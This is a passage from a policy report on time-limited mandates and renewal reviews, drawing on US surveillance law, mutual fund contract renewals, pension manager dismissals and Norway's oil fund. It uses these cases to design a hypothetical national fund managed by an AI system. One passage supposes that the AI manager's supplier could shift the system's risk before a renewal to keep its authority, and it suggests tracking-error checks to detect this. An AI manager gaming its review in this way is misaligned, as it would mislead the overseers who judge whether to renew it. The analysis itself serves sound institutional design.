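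Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replies that sunset clauses seldom give legislators better information. Legislators cannot know in advance which parts of a law will need review, or when. Even if useful evidence arrives, pressure from interest groups often keeps them from acting on it. More basically, she argues, Congress makes and enforces its own procedures, so it can evade any that become inconvenient. The House, for example, routinely waives its rule against unauthorized spending.

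Her main examples come from tax law. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen fairly minor tax provisions were due to expire. A congressional list for 2009 to 2020 contained 251, with 69 expiring in 2010. A tax cut with an end date looks cheaper in official estimates, which makes it easier to pass under budget rules. Each expiry gives legislators another chance to extract campaign donations and other rents from groups that want the tax cut to continue. The end dates also make it harder for businesses to plan.

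The surveillance record supports Kysar's view of where information comes from. Leaks, courts and inspectors general uncovered the most serious problems, and the 2011 and 2012 renewals passed while the public knew almost nothing about the programmes. Brookings judges that surveillance was probably last a mainstream national topic after Snowden's leak, which no deadline prompted, whereas Alexander Hamilton had expected every renewal to rouse public attention.

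The history of these powers supports Gersen on control. Once the facts were public, supporters of an unchanged law could not simply wait, because the powers would expire. This gave reformers leverage in 2015 and again in 2024, although they failed to win a warrant requirement. The audits ordered in 2006 also modestly support Gersen on information, because they were a source of evidence that a renewal created and that outlasted the renewal itself. A sunset clause seems to work best when someone else is already collecting evidence, which for an AI fund manager would mean continuous independent records of its decisions.

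Short extensions are harder to interpret. They fit the bargaining prediction, and Congress has used them before most of its contested surveillance renewals, but they can also give negotiators time to finish serious work. In 2006 and 2024, Congress followed short extensions with longer laws that made real changes, while after the extensions of 2009 to 2011 it renewed the powers for another four years on the same terms. Repeated extensions of a few weeks would harm a fund whatever the reason for them, because an AI manager that might lose its authority within a month could not sensibly commit money to a long investment.

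The two scholars disagree less about new powers than their conclusions suggest. Gersen would presume in favour of temporary laws when a risk is newly recognised, and Kysar's presumption against them is weaker for emergencies and experiments. Giving an AI system control of a national fund would be an experiment at first. But the fund also resembles tax law, because well-organised groups could gain a great deal of money from its terms. After two or three renewals, the case for treating the arrangement as an experiment would weaken, and those groups would have learned when to lobby.

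### Winning consent with a time limit

A government might offer an end date mainly to persuade opponents to let an AI system manage the fund. Opponents get a second chance to object, and supporters may accept the risk because they expect a successful trial to win people over. Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested whether such an offer changes people's minds in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*.

In autumn 2019, researchers recruited 1,639 American adults and randomly assigned each to read one of 18 versions of a proposed law, with about 91 readers per version. The law had no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or a conditional one that depended on an evaluation of the law. It dealt with either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Participants then rated their support for the law, the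 good faith of its sponsors and its likely effectiveness.

Sunset clauses did not raise overall support for the laws, but they did raise liberals' support for conservative laws, whether the clause was ordinary or conditional. Liberals also became more likely to think that the sponsors meant well and that a future Congress would change the law if it failed. Conservatives thought slightly better of the sponsors of liberal laws that had a sunset clause, but were no more willing to support the laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises.

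They offer several explanations, all devised after seeing the results. Liberals may have cared more about reducing overdoses and improving the health of Medicaid patients, or been more willing to let later evidence decide. Republicans also controlled the White House and the Senate at the time, which may have made liberals more willing to compromise. The one-sided result depends on smaller groups within the sample, so it is less certain than the finding of no overall gain. Unlike legislators, members of the public judging an invented law have nothing to trade.

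In April 2024, by contrast, conservative Republicans in the House blocked a bill to renew Section 702 for five years. Republican leaders cut the term to two years, partly because the objectors hoped that Trump would be president by the next deadline and that they could negotiate with him instead. The shorter term won conservatives over at least enough to let the bill reach a vote, and it passed by 273 votes to 147. Trump's administration later asked for a renewal without changes, but the deadline still let the objectors withhold their votes.

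Members of Congress who accepted the Patriot Act in 2001 because parts of it would expire got less than they expected, since 14 of the 16 temporary provisions became permanent at the first renewal. A time limit on an AI manager's authority might persuade some opponents, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that a time limit alone would bring broad agreement. The opponents it did persuade would be relying on a real second decision, and the limit would give them very little if a bare majority could remove it at the first renewal. One safeguard would be a constitutional rule requiring a larger majority to make the authority permanent than to renew it for another five years.

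## Annual renewal of investment advisers' contracts in American mutual funds

A mutual fund pools investors' savings and has no employees. It pays an investment adviser, usually the firm that set up the fund, to choose its investments. A board of directors oversees the adviser on the investors' behalf. The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires regular approval of the adviser's contract.

These contracts are the closest precedent for the invented fund's sunset clause, because only one manager's authority to invest expires, while the fund and its assets remain. Unlike Congress, the directors who renew the contracts have no unrelated demands to make, such as an election bill or a railway. Disputes over renewal therefore tend to concern the adviser's fees and service, and the usual complaint is that directors demand too little of the adviser.

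### What Section 15 requires

Section 15 of the act lets an adviser serve a fund only under a written contract that states the adviser's pay precisely. Once shareholders approve the contract, it can run for two years. After that, it continues only if the board or the shareholders approve it at least once a year. Either can also end it at any time, without penalty, on no more than 60 days' notice.

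The independent directors, who have no stake in the contract and no disqualifying tie to the adviser, must also approve each renewal. They vote separately, in person, at a meeting called for the purpose. Until Congress amended the law in 1970, a shareholder vote could replace this separate approval. The amendments also required directors to request the information they reasonably need to judge the contract, and the adviser to supply it.

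The contract ends automatically if the adviser assigns it to another firm. Selling the adviser itself can count as an assignment, so the fund must then decide whether to keep the adviser under its new owner. The sellers may keep their profit if at least 75 per cent of the fund's directors are independent of both the old adviser and the new one for three years after the sale, and if the sale does not impose an unfair burden on the fund.

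When directors evaluate the contract, they may not consider the price a buyer paid for the adviser. The buyer therefore can't cite a high price to justify a higher fee, and the fund can't cite it to claim a share of the proceeds. In 1781, by contrast, George Savile wanted Parliament to begin by considering what the Bank of England's charter was worth.

The invented fund would need an assignment rule. A company with a five-year contract to manage 10,000 billion would be an attractive takeover target, and without such a rule a buyer could gain control of the manager with no public vote. The law would need a separate provision on whether replacing one AI model with another also ends the authority.

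*The Risk of Outsourcing* (Lee, Patel and Venkatesan, 2026) explains that a fund's board can dismiss an adviser without consulting shareholders, but both the board and the shareholders must approve a new one. An interim adviser can serve for up to 150 days before shareholders vote. The main adviser may also hire other firms, called sub-advisers, to run some or all of a portfolio. Many fund groups have permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, to change sub-advisers without a shareholder vote.

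Shareholder votes are expensive because funds have to reach many people who seldom vote. Votes on changing the legal classification of 73 funds cost $66 million, or more than $900,000 a fund, according to the funds' trade association (ICI, 2026). All the campaigns in the association's survey, which covered 2020 to 2025, cost between $675 million and $1.14 billion in total, according to Mondaq.

These costs favour the existing adviser even if directors are unhappy with it. If the law governing the invented fund named a fallback in advance, refusing to renew the AI manager's authority would not require a second vote on who takes over.

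### What directors request and weigh

A renewal usually starts when the board sends the adviser a list of questions. Directors may then read hundreds or thousands of pages of answers, according to *Overview of Mutual Fund Governance*, a defence of fund boards from the Independent Directors Council. They often also consult their own lawyers and outside consultants.

Section 15 does not list the information that directors need. In practice they follow a list that courts developed in lawsuits over excessive fees, starting with a 1982 case called *Gartenberg*. Cohen (2023), in *SEC Probes Fund Section 15(c) Process*, gives the main items:

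- the nature and quality of the adviser's services
- what those services cost the adviser
- the adviser's profit from the contract
- whether the adviser's costs fall, relative to assets, as the fund grows
- fees at comparable funds
- "fall-out" benefits, which are indirect gains the adviser makes from managing the fund

Courts also consider how independent, expert and careful the directors were. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's guide *Board Oversight of Advisory Agreement Renewals* (2025) describes most of these items as difficult for directors. Funds must publish the reasons for the board's decision, as IDC's *Advisory Contract Approval* explains.

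An adviser's fee breaks the law only if it is so large that it bears no reasonable relationship to the services and could not have come from bargaining between unrelated parties. The Supreme Court endorsed this test in 2010 and added that if independent directors considered the relevant factors, their approval deserves considerable weight, even if a court would have weighed those factors differently. A long record of questions and answers therefore helps protect the adviser in court, even if the directors never seriously considered refusing.

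According to Mondaq's *OCIE to Fund Boards*, SEC examiners found boards that "may not have requested or considered" the information they needed to evaluate the adviser's contract. Penalties for directors have been light. In one of two enforcement actions Cohen describes that named independent directors, the SEC fined each director $3,250.

### When boards change fees or advisers

Warner and Wu (2011) found in *Why Do Mutual Fund Advisory Contracts Change?* that good performance led to higher fees, but that very poor performance did not make a fee cut more likely.

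On this evidence, an adviser gains more from a good record at renewal than it loses from a terrible one. It may still lose income when investors leave, because most advisers earn a percentage of the fund's assets. Citizens can't take their share of a national fund elsewhere, so the renewing body would have to do more to discipline a manager that performs badly.

A study of contract changes may also miss some of what directors achieve, because a temporary fee waiver or a new portfolio manager could help investors without altering the contract. But if directors pressed failing advisers hard, that would probably lead to more frequent fee cuts.

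Dismissals are rarer than fee changes. The IDC accepts that directors typically do not fire advisers, and thinks they should consider dismissal only as a last resort, as in a case of fraud.

### Birdthistle's criticism and the case for directors

In March 2022, William Birdthistle, a law professor who had recently become director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, addressed the industry's conference. He borrowed the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving a failing organisation and using one's voice to change it. Birdthistle observed that few investors leave funds with poor returns and relatively high fees, and that investors rarely vote, because they can expect to gain too little to justify informing themselves. No investor had ever won a lawsuit over excessive fees, and he said that if no adviser can lose, "one wonders whether the duty enacted in the statute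 is truly being honored".

His speech did not mention the annual renewals. But that spring, SEC staff asked selected funds for board minutes and records of contract approvals going back to January 2018. They gave no reason, but Cohen connects the requests with Birdthistle's concerns. In an earlier book, Birdthistle had written that some trustees protected investors better than others. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, had written more harshly in a book of his own that directors too often fell into "acquiescence to whatever the adviser proposes".

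The IDC defends boards by arguing that directors have leverage without dismissing the adviser. It says they often obtain fee cuts, waivers or lower rates once a fund passes a set size. They can also press the adviser to appoint a new portfolio manager or spend more on research. At more than 90 per cent of fund groups, at least three-quarters of the directors are independent, and an adviser cannot remove an independent director. The IDC compares replacing an adviser to replacing a company's entire operating staff, and adds that investors chose the fund because they wanted that adviser.

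Directors could in principle have leverage over advisers without dismissing them. Texas legislators closed few agencies, but the occasional closure made the threat credible to the rest. Fund directors almost never dismiss an adviser, so their threat is weaker, and Warner and Wu's finding on poor performers suggests that they seldom use it where it would matter most. Cohen notes that average fund costs have fallen, but price competition may explain that.

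One board's experience suggests that its leverage over its adviser came partly from the SEC. A trustee of a small fund told Fund Directions (*Trustees grapple with 15(c) procedures amid regulatory scrutiny of fund fees*) that the board had tried for years to make the adviser hire more staff. It succeeded about a year after Birdthistle's speech. The trustee thought the board's arguments carried more weight because the SEC seemed readier to intervene. This is a single anonymous account, and the adviser might have hired the staff anyway. Still, the board had presumably renewed the contract each year without getting the staff it wanted.

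The IDC's point about investors' choice applies only weakly to a national fund, because citizens would not have chosen the AI manager by buying into the fund, and many may have opposed it from the start. Its point about disruption does apply, unless the law already provides for a replacement.

### Pension funds that do dismiss managers

Plan sponsors are the employers, public bodies and other organisations responsible for pension plans and similar pools of money. They often divide their assets among outside managers and dismiss those who disappoint them. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (2008), Goyal and Wahal studied the decisions of 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003.

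Sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but those managers did not beat their benchmarks after being hired. Sponsors dismissed managers for several reasons, including poor returns. The dismissed managers then typically matched their benchmarks and sometimes beat them.

Goyal and Wahal also examined dismissals they could match with the hiring that followed. If the sponsors had kept the managers they dismissed, their returns would have been no different from those the replacements earned. Moving a portfolio between managers costs money, so sponsors lose money on a switch that leaves returns unchanged.

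Luck is a likely explanation. Suppose 1,000 managers have no skill, and each has an even chance of beating the benchmark in any year. After three years, about 125 will have beaten it every year and about 125 will have trailed it every year. A sponsor who replaces a manager from the second group with one from the first should expect no improvement, because both managers have the same prospects even though their records seem to justify the change.

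The study does not show that the power to dismiss is worthless. Fear of dismissal might make all managers work harder, including the replacements, and the study cannot detect that by comparing dismissed managers with their replacements. Some dismissals also had nothing to do with returns. A sponsor that removes a manager for breaking its mandate may be right to do so even if returns stay the same.

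Other evidence suggests that some replacements help. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arnold and others, which found that mutual funds' risk-adjusted returns improved relative to other funds after they replaced poorly performing sub-advisers. Fund groups may know more about their sub-advisers than pension sponsors know about outside managers. But funds with unusually bad returns tend to recover anyway, so the result depends on how closely the comparison funds matched these funds before the replacements.

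### Personal connections in hiring

Sponsors also tend to hire people they know. In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2024) found that managers with personal connections to a sponsor were more likely to win its business. These connections mattered about as much as past performance, yet connected managers did not earn higher returns after being hired.

The data on connections came from Relationship Science, a firm that maps professional ties, according to Daniels School of Business' *Understanding the Role of Investment Managers in Capital Allocation* (2025). The sample covered $1.6 trillion and nearly 7,000 mandates between 2002 and 2017. A manager at the 75th percentile of past performance was 30 per cent more likely to be chosen than one at the 25th, according to Institutional Investor's *Asset Owners Hire the Managers They Know And End Up Underperforming*.

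In the 2020 version of the paper, Goyal and colleagues reported that the chosen firms later earned significantly less than the firms that sponsors had passed over, and that connected firms often did significantly worse than unconnected ones. The abstract of the published version makes only the safer claim that connections did not raise returns.

A connection could have helped sponsors by giving them private knowledge of a manager's ability, but there is no sign of this in the returns. For the invented fund, the connections to watch are between the AI system's supplier and the people who vote on renewal or advise the voters, including consultants. A rule against recent employment by the supplier would cover only some of these ties, so voters and their advisers should also have to disclose the rest before the vote.

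### Risk-taking when retention is in doubt

A manager may also change how it invests to survive its next review. Lee and colleagues looked for this behaviour in American equity funds from 1999 to 2024, using about 43,000 yearly observations of about 4,000 funds. They compared in-house funds, whose own group manages the money, with "outsourced" funds, which use at least one outside adviser. More than half of the outside advisers managed only one such fund, so losing it would have been very costly. Outsourced funds were also 60 per cent more likely than in-house funds to close after poor performance.

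Lee and colleagues compare the adviser's position to a bet that pays a fixed amount if the fund beats a threshold and nothing otherwise. An adviser far ahead of or far behind the benchmark halfway through the year will probably stay there. An adviser close to it might take more risk in the hope of finishing ahead.

To test this, they divided each fund's tracking error in the second half of the year by its tracking error in the first half. A ratio above one means the fund tracked its benchmark less closely in the second half. They then squared the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's at mid-year, so that being ahead and being behind counted equally. If managers add the most risk when the two returns are close, the ratio should fall as the squared gap grows.

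It did, and the slope was about twice as steep for outsourced funds, at −1.643 compared with −0.853 for in-house funds. Lee and colleagues describe this as twice as much risk-shifting, but both effects are small in absolute terms. A gap of ten percentage points is 0.1 as a decimal, or 0.01 when squared. Averaged across funds that far ahead of and behind the benchmark, the ratio is about 0.016 lower than at the benchmark for outsourced funds and 0.009 lower for in-house funds. If tracking error had been 4 percentage points in the first half, those differences would amount to only about 0.07 and 0.03 percentage points of tracking error.

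Other results strengthen the case that outsourcing causes the pattern. To account for other possible differences, Lee and colleagues paired outsourced funds with in-house funds of similar size, age, cost, turnover and past returns, in the same year and investment style. The difference in slopes remained, though one of the two matching methods gave weaker evidence. The researchers also used the number of funds a group already had when it launched each new one, since groups with many funds are more likely to outsource. The slope was again steeper for outsourced funds.

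No data record why an adviser changed its risk, so the motive is an inference. Two patterns support the view that advisers did so to keep their contracts. In-house portfolio managers shifted risk more if they earned performance bonuses, but in outsourced funds, such bonuses for individual managers made no clear difference. Outside advisers with several funds, who had less to lose from one dismissal, also shifted risk less.

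Fear of dismissal does not fit perfectly as a motive, however, because it should make an adviser who is slightly ahead of its benchmark more cautious. Suppose an adviser keeps its contract only if it finishes the year ahead of the benchmark, and its active return in the second half averages zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If it is one point behind at mid-year, it has a 31 per cent chance of finishing ahead, and doubling the standard deviation to 4 points raises that chance to 40 per cent. But if it is one point ahead, the same doubling lowers its chance from 69 to 60 per cent.

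Lee and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction, with funds that were ahead adding slightly more risk than funds equally far behind. This could be because boards expect an adviser to beat the benchmark by some margin, or because advisers have other motives. The study is good evidence that outsourced funds respond more strongly to their mid-year position, but weaker evidence that this is because advisers fear losing the contract.

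The cost to investors is modest but worth avoiding. Outsourced funds trailed in-house funds by about 0.066 percentage points a quarter in the main regression, though the paper's introduction gives the gap as 0.11. Most of the shortfall was in outsourced funds that had sharply increased their risk. In the invented fund, 0.066 points a quarter would be about 26 billion a year.

Outsourced funds that carried the outside adviser's name shifted risk 63 per cent less than the average outsourced fund, perhaps because a bad result would damage the adviser's reputation. Funds with an adviser nearby also shifted risk less. Having several advisers was associated with less risk-shifting only when the fund was behind.

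An AI fund manager's supplier would have the same reason to keep its contract, and might be able to adjust how much risk the system takes before a renewal. If renewal depended on beating the benchmark over five years, a supplier slightly behind in year four would gain from taking more risk, while one slightly ahead would gain from copying the benchmark and collecting its fee for little work. The renewing body could check for both by comparing tracking error in the final year with that in earlier years, adjusting for market volatility. It should also avoid a published pass mark.

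### Automatic approval and dismissal on weak evidence

Mutual fund boards and pension sponsors fail in different ways. A board can approve a poor adviser year after year because refusal is costly and courts demand little of it. A sponsor can be willing to dismiss a manager but base the decision on past returns, which predict almost nothing about performance over the next few years.

A remedy for either automatic approval or decisions based on luck can easily make the other problem worse. If the invented fund's law required dismissal when the AI manager trailed its benchmark over five years, approval would no longer be automatic, but the manager could keep or lose its authority through luck. If the law instead required the renewing body to ignore evidence on returns unless it was overwhelming, the body would almost always renew.

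A renewing body can examine more than returns, and much of the rest is easier to judge. A fee cut of one-hundredth of a percentage point would save the invented fund 1 billion a year, whatever markets did. A trade that broke the mandate is a fault even if it made money, and the Texas reviewers applied the same principle when they looked beyond the state lottery's record sales. Yearly reviews suit questions like these, and directors could ask them much more forcefully than they do now. Judging skill requires a longer record, and Norway's reviewers have had to consider how long.

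## Norway's four-yearly review of its oil fund manager

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, has managed the oil fund for almost 30 years under a mandate with no end date. Every four years, the Ministry of Finance reviews how the bank has used its freedom to depart from the benchmark. This works like a review clause but rests on custom, since Norges Bank describes the reviews as established practice. They have taken place regularly since 2009 without the threat of expiry that drives reviews in Texas.

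### Who decides what

The fund was worth 21,268 billion kroner at the end of 2025. The Ministry of Finance chooses the benchmark and writes the mandate, and parliament endorses the decisions that matter most for return and risk. The most important of these is how much of the fund to hold in equities, now 70 per cent, with the rest in bonds. Norges Bank chooses the individual investments. According to the ministry's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), about 97 per cent of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the benchmark, so the bank's own decisions account for about 3 per cent.

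The mandate limits those decisions by requiring the bank to keep the fund's expected tracking error at or below 1.25 percentage points. The fund's active return is its return minus the benchmark's, and tracking error is the standard deviation of active returns, a measure of how much they vary from year to year. If active returns followed a bell curve, a fund at this limit would have an active return within 1.25 points of its average in about two years out of three.

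Norges Bank estimates expected tracking error from three years of market prices. In September 2025 the figure was 0.41 percentage points, a third of the limit. The bank leaves room because the estimate rises in volatile markets even if its holdings stay the same. If it were already at the limit, it would have to cut risk during a panic, when it thinks the returns for taking risk are highest. A bell curve also understates the danger of rare, large losses, and the bank's board has a second limit for extreme conditions. The fund's expected shortfall against the benchmark, averaged over the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes, must not exceed 3.75 percentage points.

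### What the reviews changed

Outside academics have written a report for each review. The table combines the timeline in *Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund (GPFG)* (Døskeland and Sjuve, 2025) with the ministry's and the bank's accounts of later changes.

| Report | What followed |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The ministry lowered the tracking-error limit after the financial crisis |
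| 2014 | The ministry last changed the scope for deviation in 2016; in 2017 it took property out of the benchmark and left the bank to decide whether to hold any |
| 2018 | Scope unchanged; from 2019 the bank could put up to 2 per cent of the fund into unlisted renewable energy |
| 2022 | Scope unchanged; the ministry decided to deduct part of the management costs when estimating what active management adds |
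| 2025 | Scope unchanged; the bank revised its property strategy |

Each change came after a report, but the report may not have caused it. The financial crisis, for example, might have led the ministry to lower the limit even without a review.

Three reviews in a row have left the scope for deviation unchanged. This is weak evidence that the ministry approves whatever the bank does, because the bank uses so little of its limit that modestly raising or lowering it would have made little difference.

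The reviewers' possible lack of independence is a better reason for concern. Døskeland also co-wrote the 2022 report. The bank supplied most of the data for the 2025 report, and both the bank and the ministry commented on the work. One stated purpose of the reviews is to strengthen confidence in the fund's management, which gives the ministry a reason to welcome favourable findings. Even so, Døskeland and Sjuve sharply criticised two of the bank's activities.

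### The gain since 1998

Døskeland and Sjuve calculate that the bank's departures from the benchmark had added 402 billion kroner after costs by the end of 2024. That is about 2 per cent of the fund's value at the time. For each month, they multiply the active return by the fund's value at the start of the month. They then assume that earlier gains grow at the benchmark's rate of return:

new total = old total × (1 + benchmark return) + fund value × active return

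If the bank gains 10 billion kroner and the benchmark then returns 5 per cent, the gain counts as 10.5 billion. The 402 billion therefore includes market growth on earlier gains.

The figure before costs is 611 billion. A fund that followed the benchmark would also have staff and trading costs, so deducting all of the bank's costs makes active management look worse than it was. Norges Bank therefore prefers to measure what active management adds by the return before costs. The Ministry of Finance's *Annual white paper on the Government Pension Fund* (2026) gives a range of 400 to 600 billion.

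The gain is small in percentage terms. Active returns after costs averaged 0.19 percentage points a year from 1998 to 2024 and 0.20 points from 2021 to 2024. The average depends heavily on the years chosen. The ministry's figure for the 20 years to 2025 is 0.12 points, and in 2025 the fund trailed its benchmark by 0.28 points, or more than 50 billion kroner.

### How long it takes to detect skill

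A positive average active return could come from skill or luck. The information ratio, which is that average divided by the tracking error, helps to separate them. For 2021 to 2024, Døskeland and Sjuve put the ratio at 0.41 after costs.

The usual test divides the average active return by its standard error, which measures how far an average could stray by chance. With independent yearly results, the standard error is the tracking error divided by the square root of the number of years. The result of the test, called the t-statistic, is therefore roughly:

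t = information ratio × √years

At a ratio of 0.41, four years of returns give a t-statistic of 0.41 × √4, or about 0.8. A manager with no skill would do at least that well about one time in five. Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of 1.96, which luck alone would exceed, in either direction, one time in twenty. Reaching 1.96 at the same ratio would take (1.96 ÷ 0.41)² years, or about 23.

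A manager whose true information ratio was 0.41 would have only an even chance of passing the test after 23 years, and would need about 47 years to have an 80 per cent chance.

The formula also assumes that results are independent from one period to the next, but the fund's good and bad months have tended to come in runs. Over the 27 years, the information ratio after costs was 0.31, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.6. When Døskeland and Sjuve allow for the runs, they find that an average at least this far from zero would occur by luck about 35 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a t-statistic of only about 0.9. For this test, the 27 years provided about as much information as nine years of independent results.

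The fund earned more than its benchmark, so Døskeland and Sjuve can fairly say that active management created substantial value. But their tests of the whole fund give little assurance that the bank will beat the benchmark again.

With the same information ratio, the invented fund's AI manager would have a t-statistic of about 0.9 after its first five-year term and would not be expected to pass the test until its fifth renewal. A renewing body that demanded statistical proof of skill would therefore dismiss almost any manager long before the manager could provide it.

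### What a four-year review can detect

Some parts of a fund are much easier to judge than the whole. By the same formula, a strategy needs an information ratio of about 1 to pass the test in four years. The bank's bond indexing strategy passed. It holds roughly the same bonds as the benchmark but tries to trade them more cheaply and profit from small price differences. It gained between 0.25 and 0.30 points a year before costs, both since 2013 and in the last four years. Its results varied so little that luck is unlikely to explain the gains (p < .01).

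Døskeland and Sjuve also detected a loss of about 0.06 points a year between 2021 and 2024 from the bank's top-level allocation strategy, which mainly consisted of holding fewer equities than the benchmark. The strategy had gained about 15 billion kroner by around 2021, but by the end of 2024 it had lost that and another 21 billion.

Døskeland and Sjuve had a reason to doubt this strategy whatever its results. Equities usually earn more than bonds over long periods because investors want compensation for the risk of a crash. Holding fewer equities gives up some of that extra return in exchange for protection against a crash, which a fund that can wait one out hardly needs. Norges Bank replied that it was partly controlling the fund's overall risk. Døskeland and Sjuve argue that if that were the main reason, the bank's other portfolios should have been taking extra market risk that needed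 offsetting. But they found that the equity portfolio's exposure to the market had also fallen.

This kind of check would suit a renewal review because it compares a manager's explanation with its positions, which reviewers can measure far more precisely than skill. They can also compare costs, which averaged 0.04 per cent of the fund a year over the last four years, compared with 0.08 per cent since 1998.

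The outside firms that Norges Bank hires to pick stocks took longer to judge. They beat their benchmarks by 1.8 percentage points a year after fees between 2013 and 2024, a result that luck would rarely produce. The American pension sponsors studied by Goyal and Wahal did much worse when they hired managers. But the evidence from the last four years alone was too weak to rule out luck. A reviewer who tests many strategies should also expect a few to look skilful by chance, so a strong result in one needs a convincing explanation.

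### The change in property strategy

Norges Bank pays for property by selling equities and bonds, and compares the property's return with what the equities and bonds it sold would have earned. Property fell short by 135 billion kroner after costs between 2017 and 2024. Døskeland and Sjuve broke down the annual shortfall of about 2.7 percentage points. The equities and bonds would have returned 5.58 per cent a year, and a broad index of the property market returned 0.87 percentage points less than that. The bank's properties and property shares trailed the index by another 1.83 percentage points. About two-thirds of the shortfall therefore came from what the bank chose to buy within the property market.

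By the usual test, even this loss could easily be bad luck (p = .50). Norges Bank acted anyway because it could explain the loss. It had bought mainly offices and shops in a few large cities, which lost value as people worked from home and shopped online. It told the ministry that it was not satisfied with the results. It planned to buy a wider range of property, drop its fixed list of cities and invest more through specialist firms.

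The change began before 6 June 2025, when the ministry formally asked the bank to contribute to the review. The bank merged its property and equity departments in January, and in the spring it hired a new head of property and began revising the strategy. It may have been preparing for the review it knew was coming, as some American agencies did before theirs. But its own three-year plan was also about to expire, which could have prompted the same work. The review's clearer effect was to make the bank explain its property losses publicly and in detail.

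The 2022 reviewers criticised how the bank's property investments were assessed. The bank said it held property to spread risk, but the rules rewarded it only for beating equities and bonds. Døskeland and Sjuve repeated much of this criticism three years later. By then, the cumulative loss on property had grown from 36 billion to 135 billion kroner. A better measure might have prompted a debate about strategy sooner, though it would not have stopped office prices from falling. Without a deadline, the ministry and the bank could leave the problem for the next review.

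Norges Bank also plans to change which assets it sells to pay for property, and expects the mix to include fewer equities. This may suit the risks of property better, but it also gives property an easier target, because bonds usually return less than equities. The bank cannot use the change to hide a loss in the fund's overall results, because the ministry sets the overall benchmark. The invented fund's law should likewise keep the AI manager and its supplier from choosing the overall benchmark. If they adopt a new comparison for part of the portfolio, the law should require them to publish results against the old one too.

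In March 2026 the ministry judged Norges Bank's active management satisfactory overall. It agreed with the bank that the fund had enough scope to deviate from its benchmark, and left that scope unchanged. If the scope had needed renewal, parliament would have been voting just after a year in which the fund trailed the benchmark. Because nothing was due to expire, the ministry could more easily look past one poor year, though it could also more easily overlook a real decline. Norges Bank accepted the four-year interval between reviews but suggested that the ministry might consider a somewhat longer one.

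### Parliament's intervention in November 2025

While the scheduled review was under way, parliament intervened in another part of the mandate, the ethical rules. These barred the fund from investing in companies that made certain products or behaved in certain ways. An independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies to exclude, and Norges Bank decided. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the fund's stakes in Israeli companies linked to the destruction of Gaza caused a political row in 2025, and that the bank sold them.

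On 23 October the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told parliament that the ethical rules needed a review. Parliament formally requested one on 4 November. Three days later the ministry appointed a commission and replaced the rules with temporary ones. The Council on Ethics could still identify companies for the bank to raise concerns with, but for almost a year the bank could not exclude companies or place them under observation, ai-CIO's *Asset Allocation* reported.

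Part of the motive was fear of a reaction abroad. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States. Norges Bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, said some practices might strengthen confidence in the fund at home but weaken its position abroad, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*.

According to the correction prediction, scheduled decisions should keep politics away from the manager at other times. Norway is an imperfect test because its law gives the bank no protected term, but its regular review did not prevent a sudden intervention. The ministry replaced the rules 15 days after Stoltenberg's speech and scheduled the public consultation for after the commission's report.

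In this intervention, parliament and the ministry changed the general rules, which are the owner's responsibility, but did not tell the bank which shares to buy. The invented fund could likewise protect the AI manager's individual decisions for five years while letting legislators amend the mandate, since a mandate frozen for that long would be hard to defend if a war broke out in a country where the fund had invested. But a government could still write a general rule with one company in mind, so the law should require it to publish its reasons and, except in an emergency, give notice.

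### The commission's report and the response

Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, led the nine-member commission. It reported on 15 October 2026 and proposed that the bank should normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The Council on Ethics would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The bank alone would decide that, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

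The most disputed proposal would let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons, provided they are based in a country that is allied with Norway and is a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent but its fund cannot invest in the companies that maintain it. The commission would largely keep the climate rules but let financial considerations override ethical ones. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, quotes a sustainable finance group's view that this would weaken the climate rules in practice.

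A Green politician called the nuclear proposal "completely crazy", and the Socialist Left, the Reds and the Liberals also opposed it. The Red Cross called it a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). The Conservatives thought the report was a good starting point, while the right-wing Progress Party welcomed the change. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government would make its own proposal after a consultation. Stoltenberg has told the trade union confederation that an updated framework from 2027 will be based on United Nations and OECD standards, according to LO (2026).

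Støre's Labour Party leads a minority government and needs both the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget. These parties could therefore demand stricter ethical rules in return for their votes, although there is no report that they have done so. A yearly budget can give small parties this kind of leverage even if the manager's authority never expires.

The temporary rules apply until a new framework replaces them. If the parties cannot agree on one, the bank still cannot exclude companies, so those who want exclusions to resume have more reason to compromise than those who don't. The choice of temporary rules can therefore shape the permanent ones. If the temporary rules had been set to expire on a fixed date, with the old rules then returning, those who want exclusions would have had the bargaining advantage.

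### The proposal for five-yearly strategy reviews

The four-yearly reviews focus on the bank's decisions, which account for a small part of the fund's value. In January 2026, a new expert council recommended that the ministry also review the investment strategy as a whole every five years. That review would cover choices that politicians make, such as the benchmark and the share of equities.

Those choices can easily matter more than the manager's skill. Since 1998 the fund's equities have returned 7.37 per cent a year and its bonds 3.86 per cent. On those figures, moving a tenth of the fund from bonds to equities would have added about 0.35 points a year, nearly twice the bank's active return after costs. The move would also have made the fund's value less stable, so the higher return alone would not have justified it.

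The ministry asked the council to begin a review of the strategy in 2026, with particular attention to bonds. It postponed its response to the council's other recommendations and has not committed to a five-yearly cycle.

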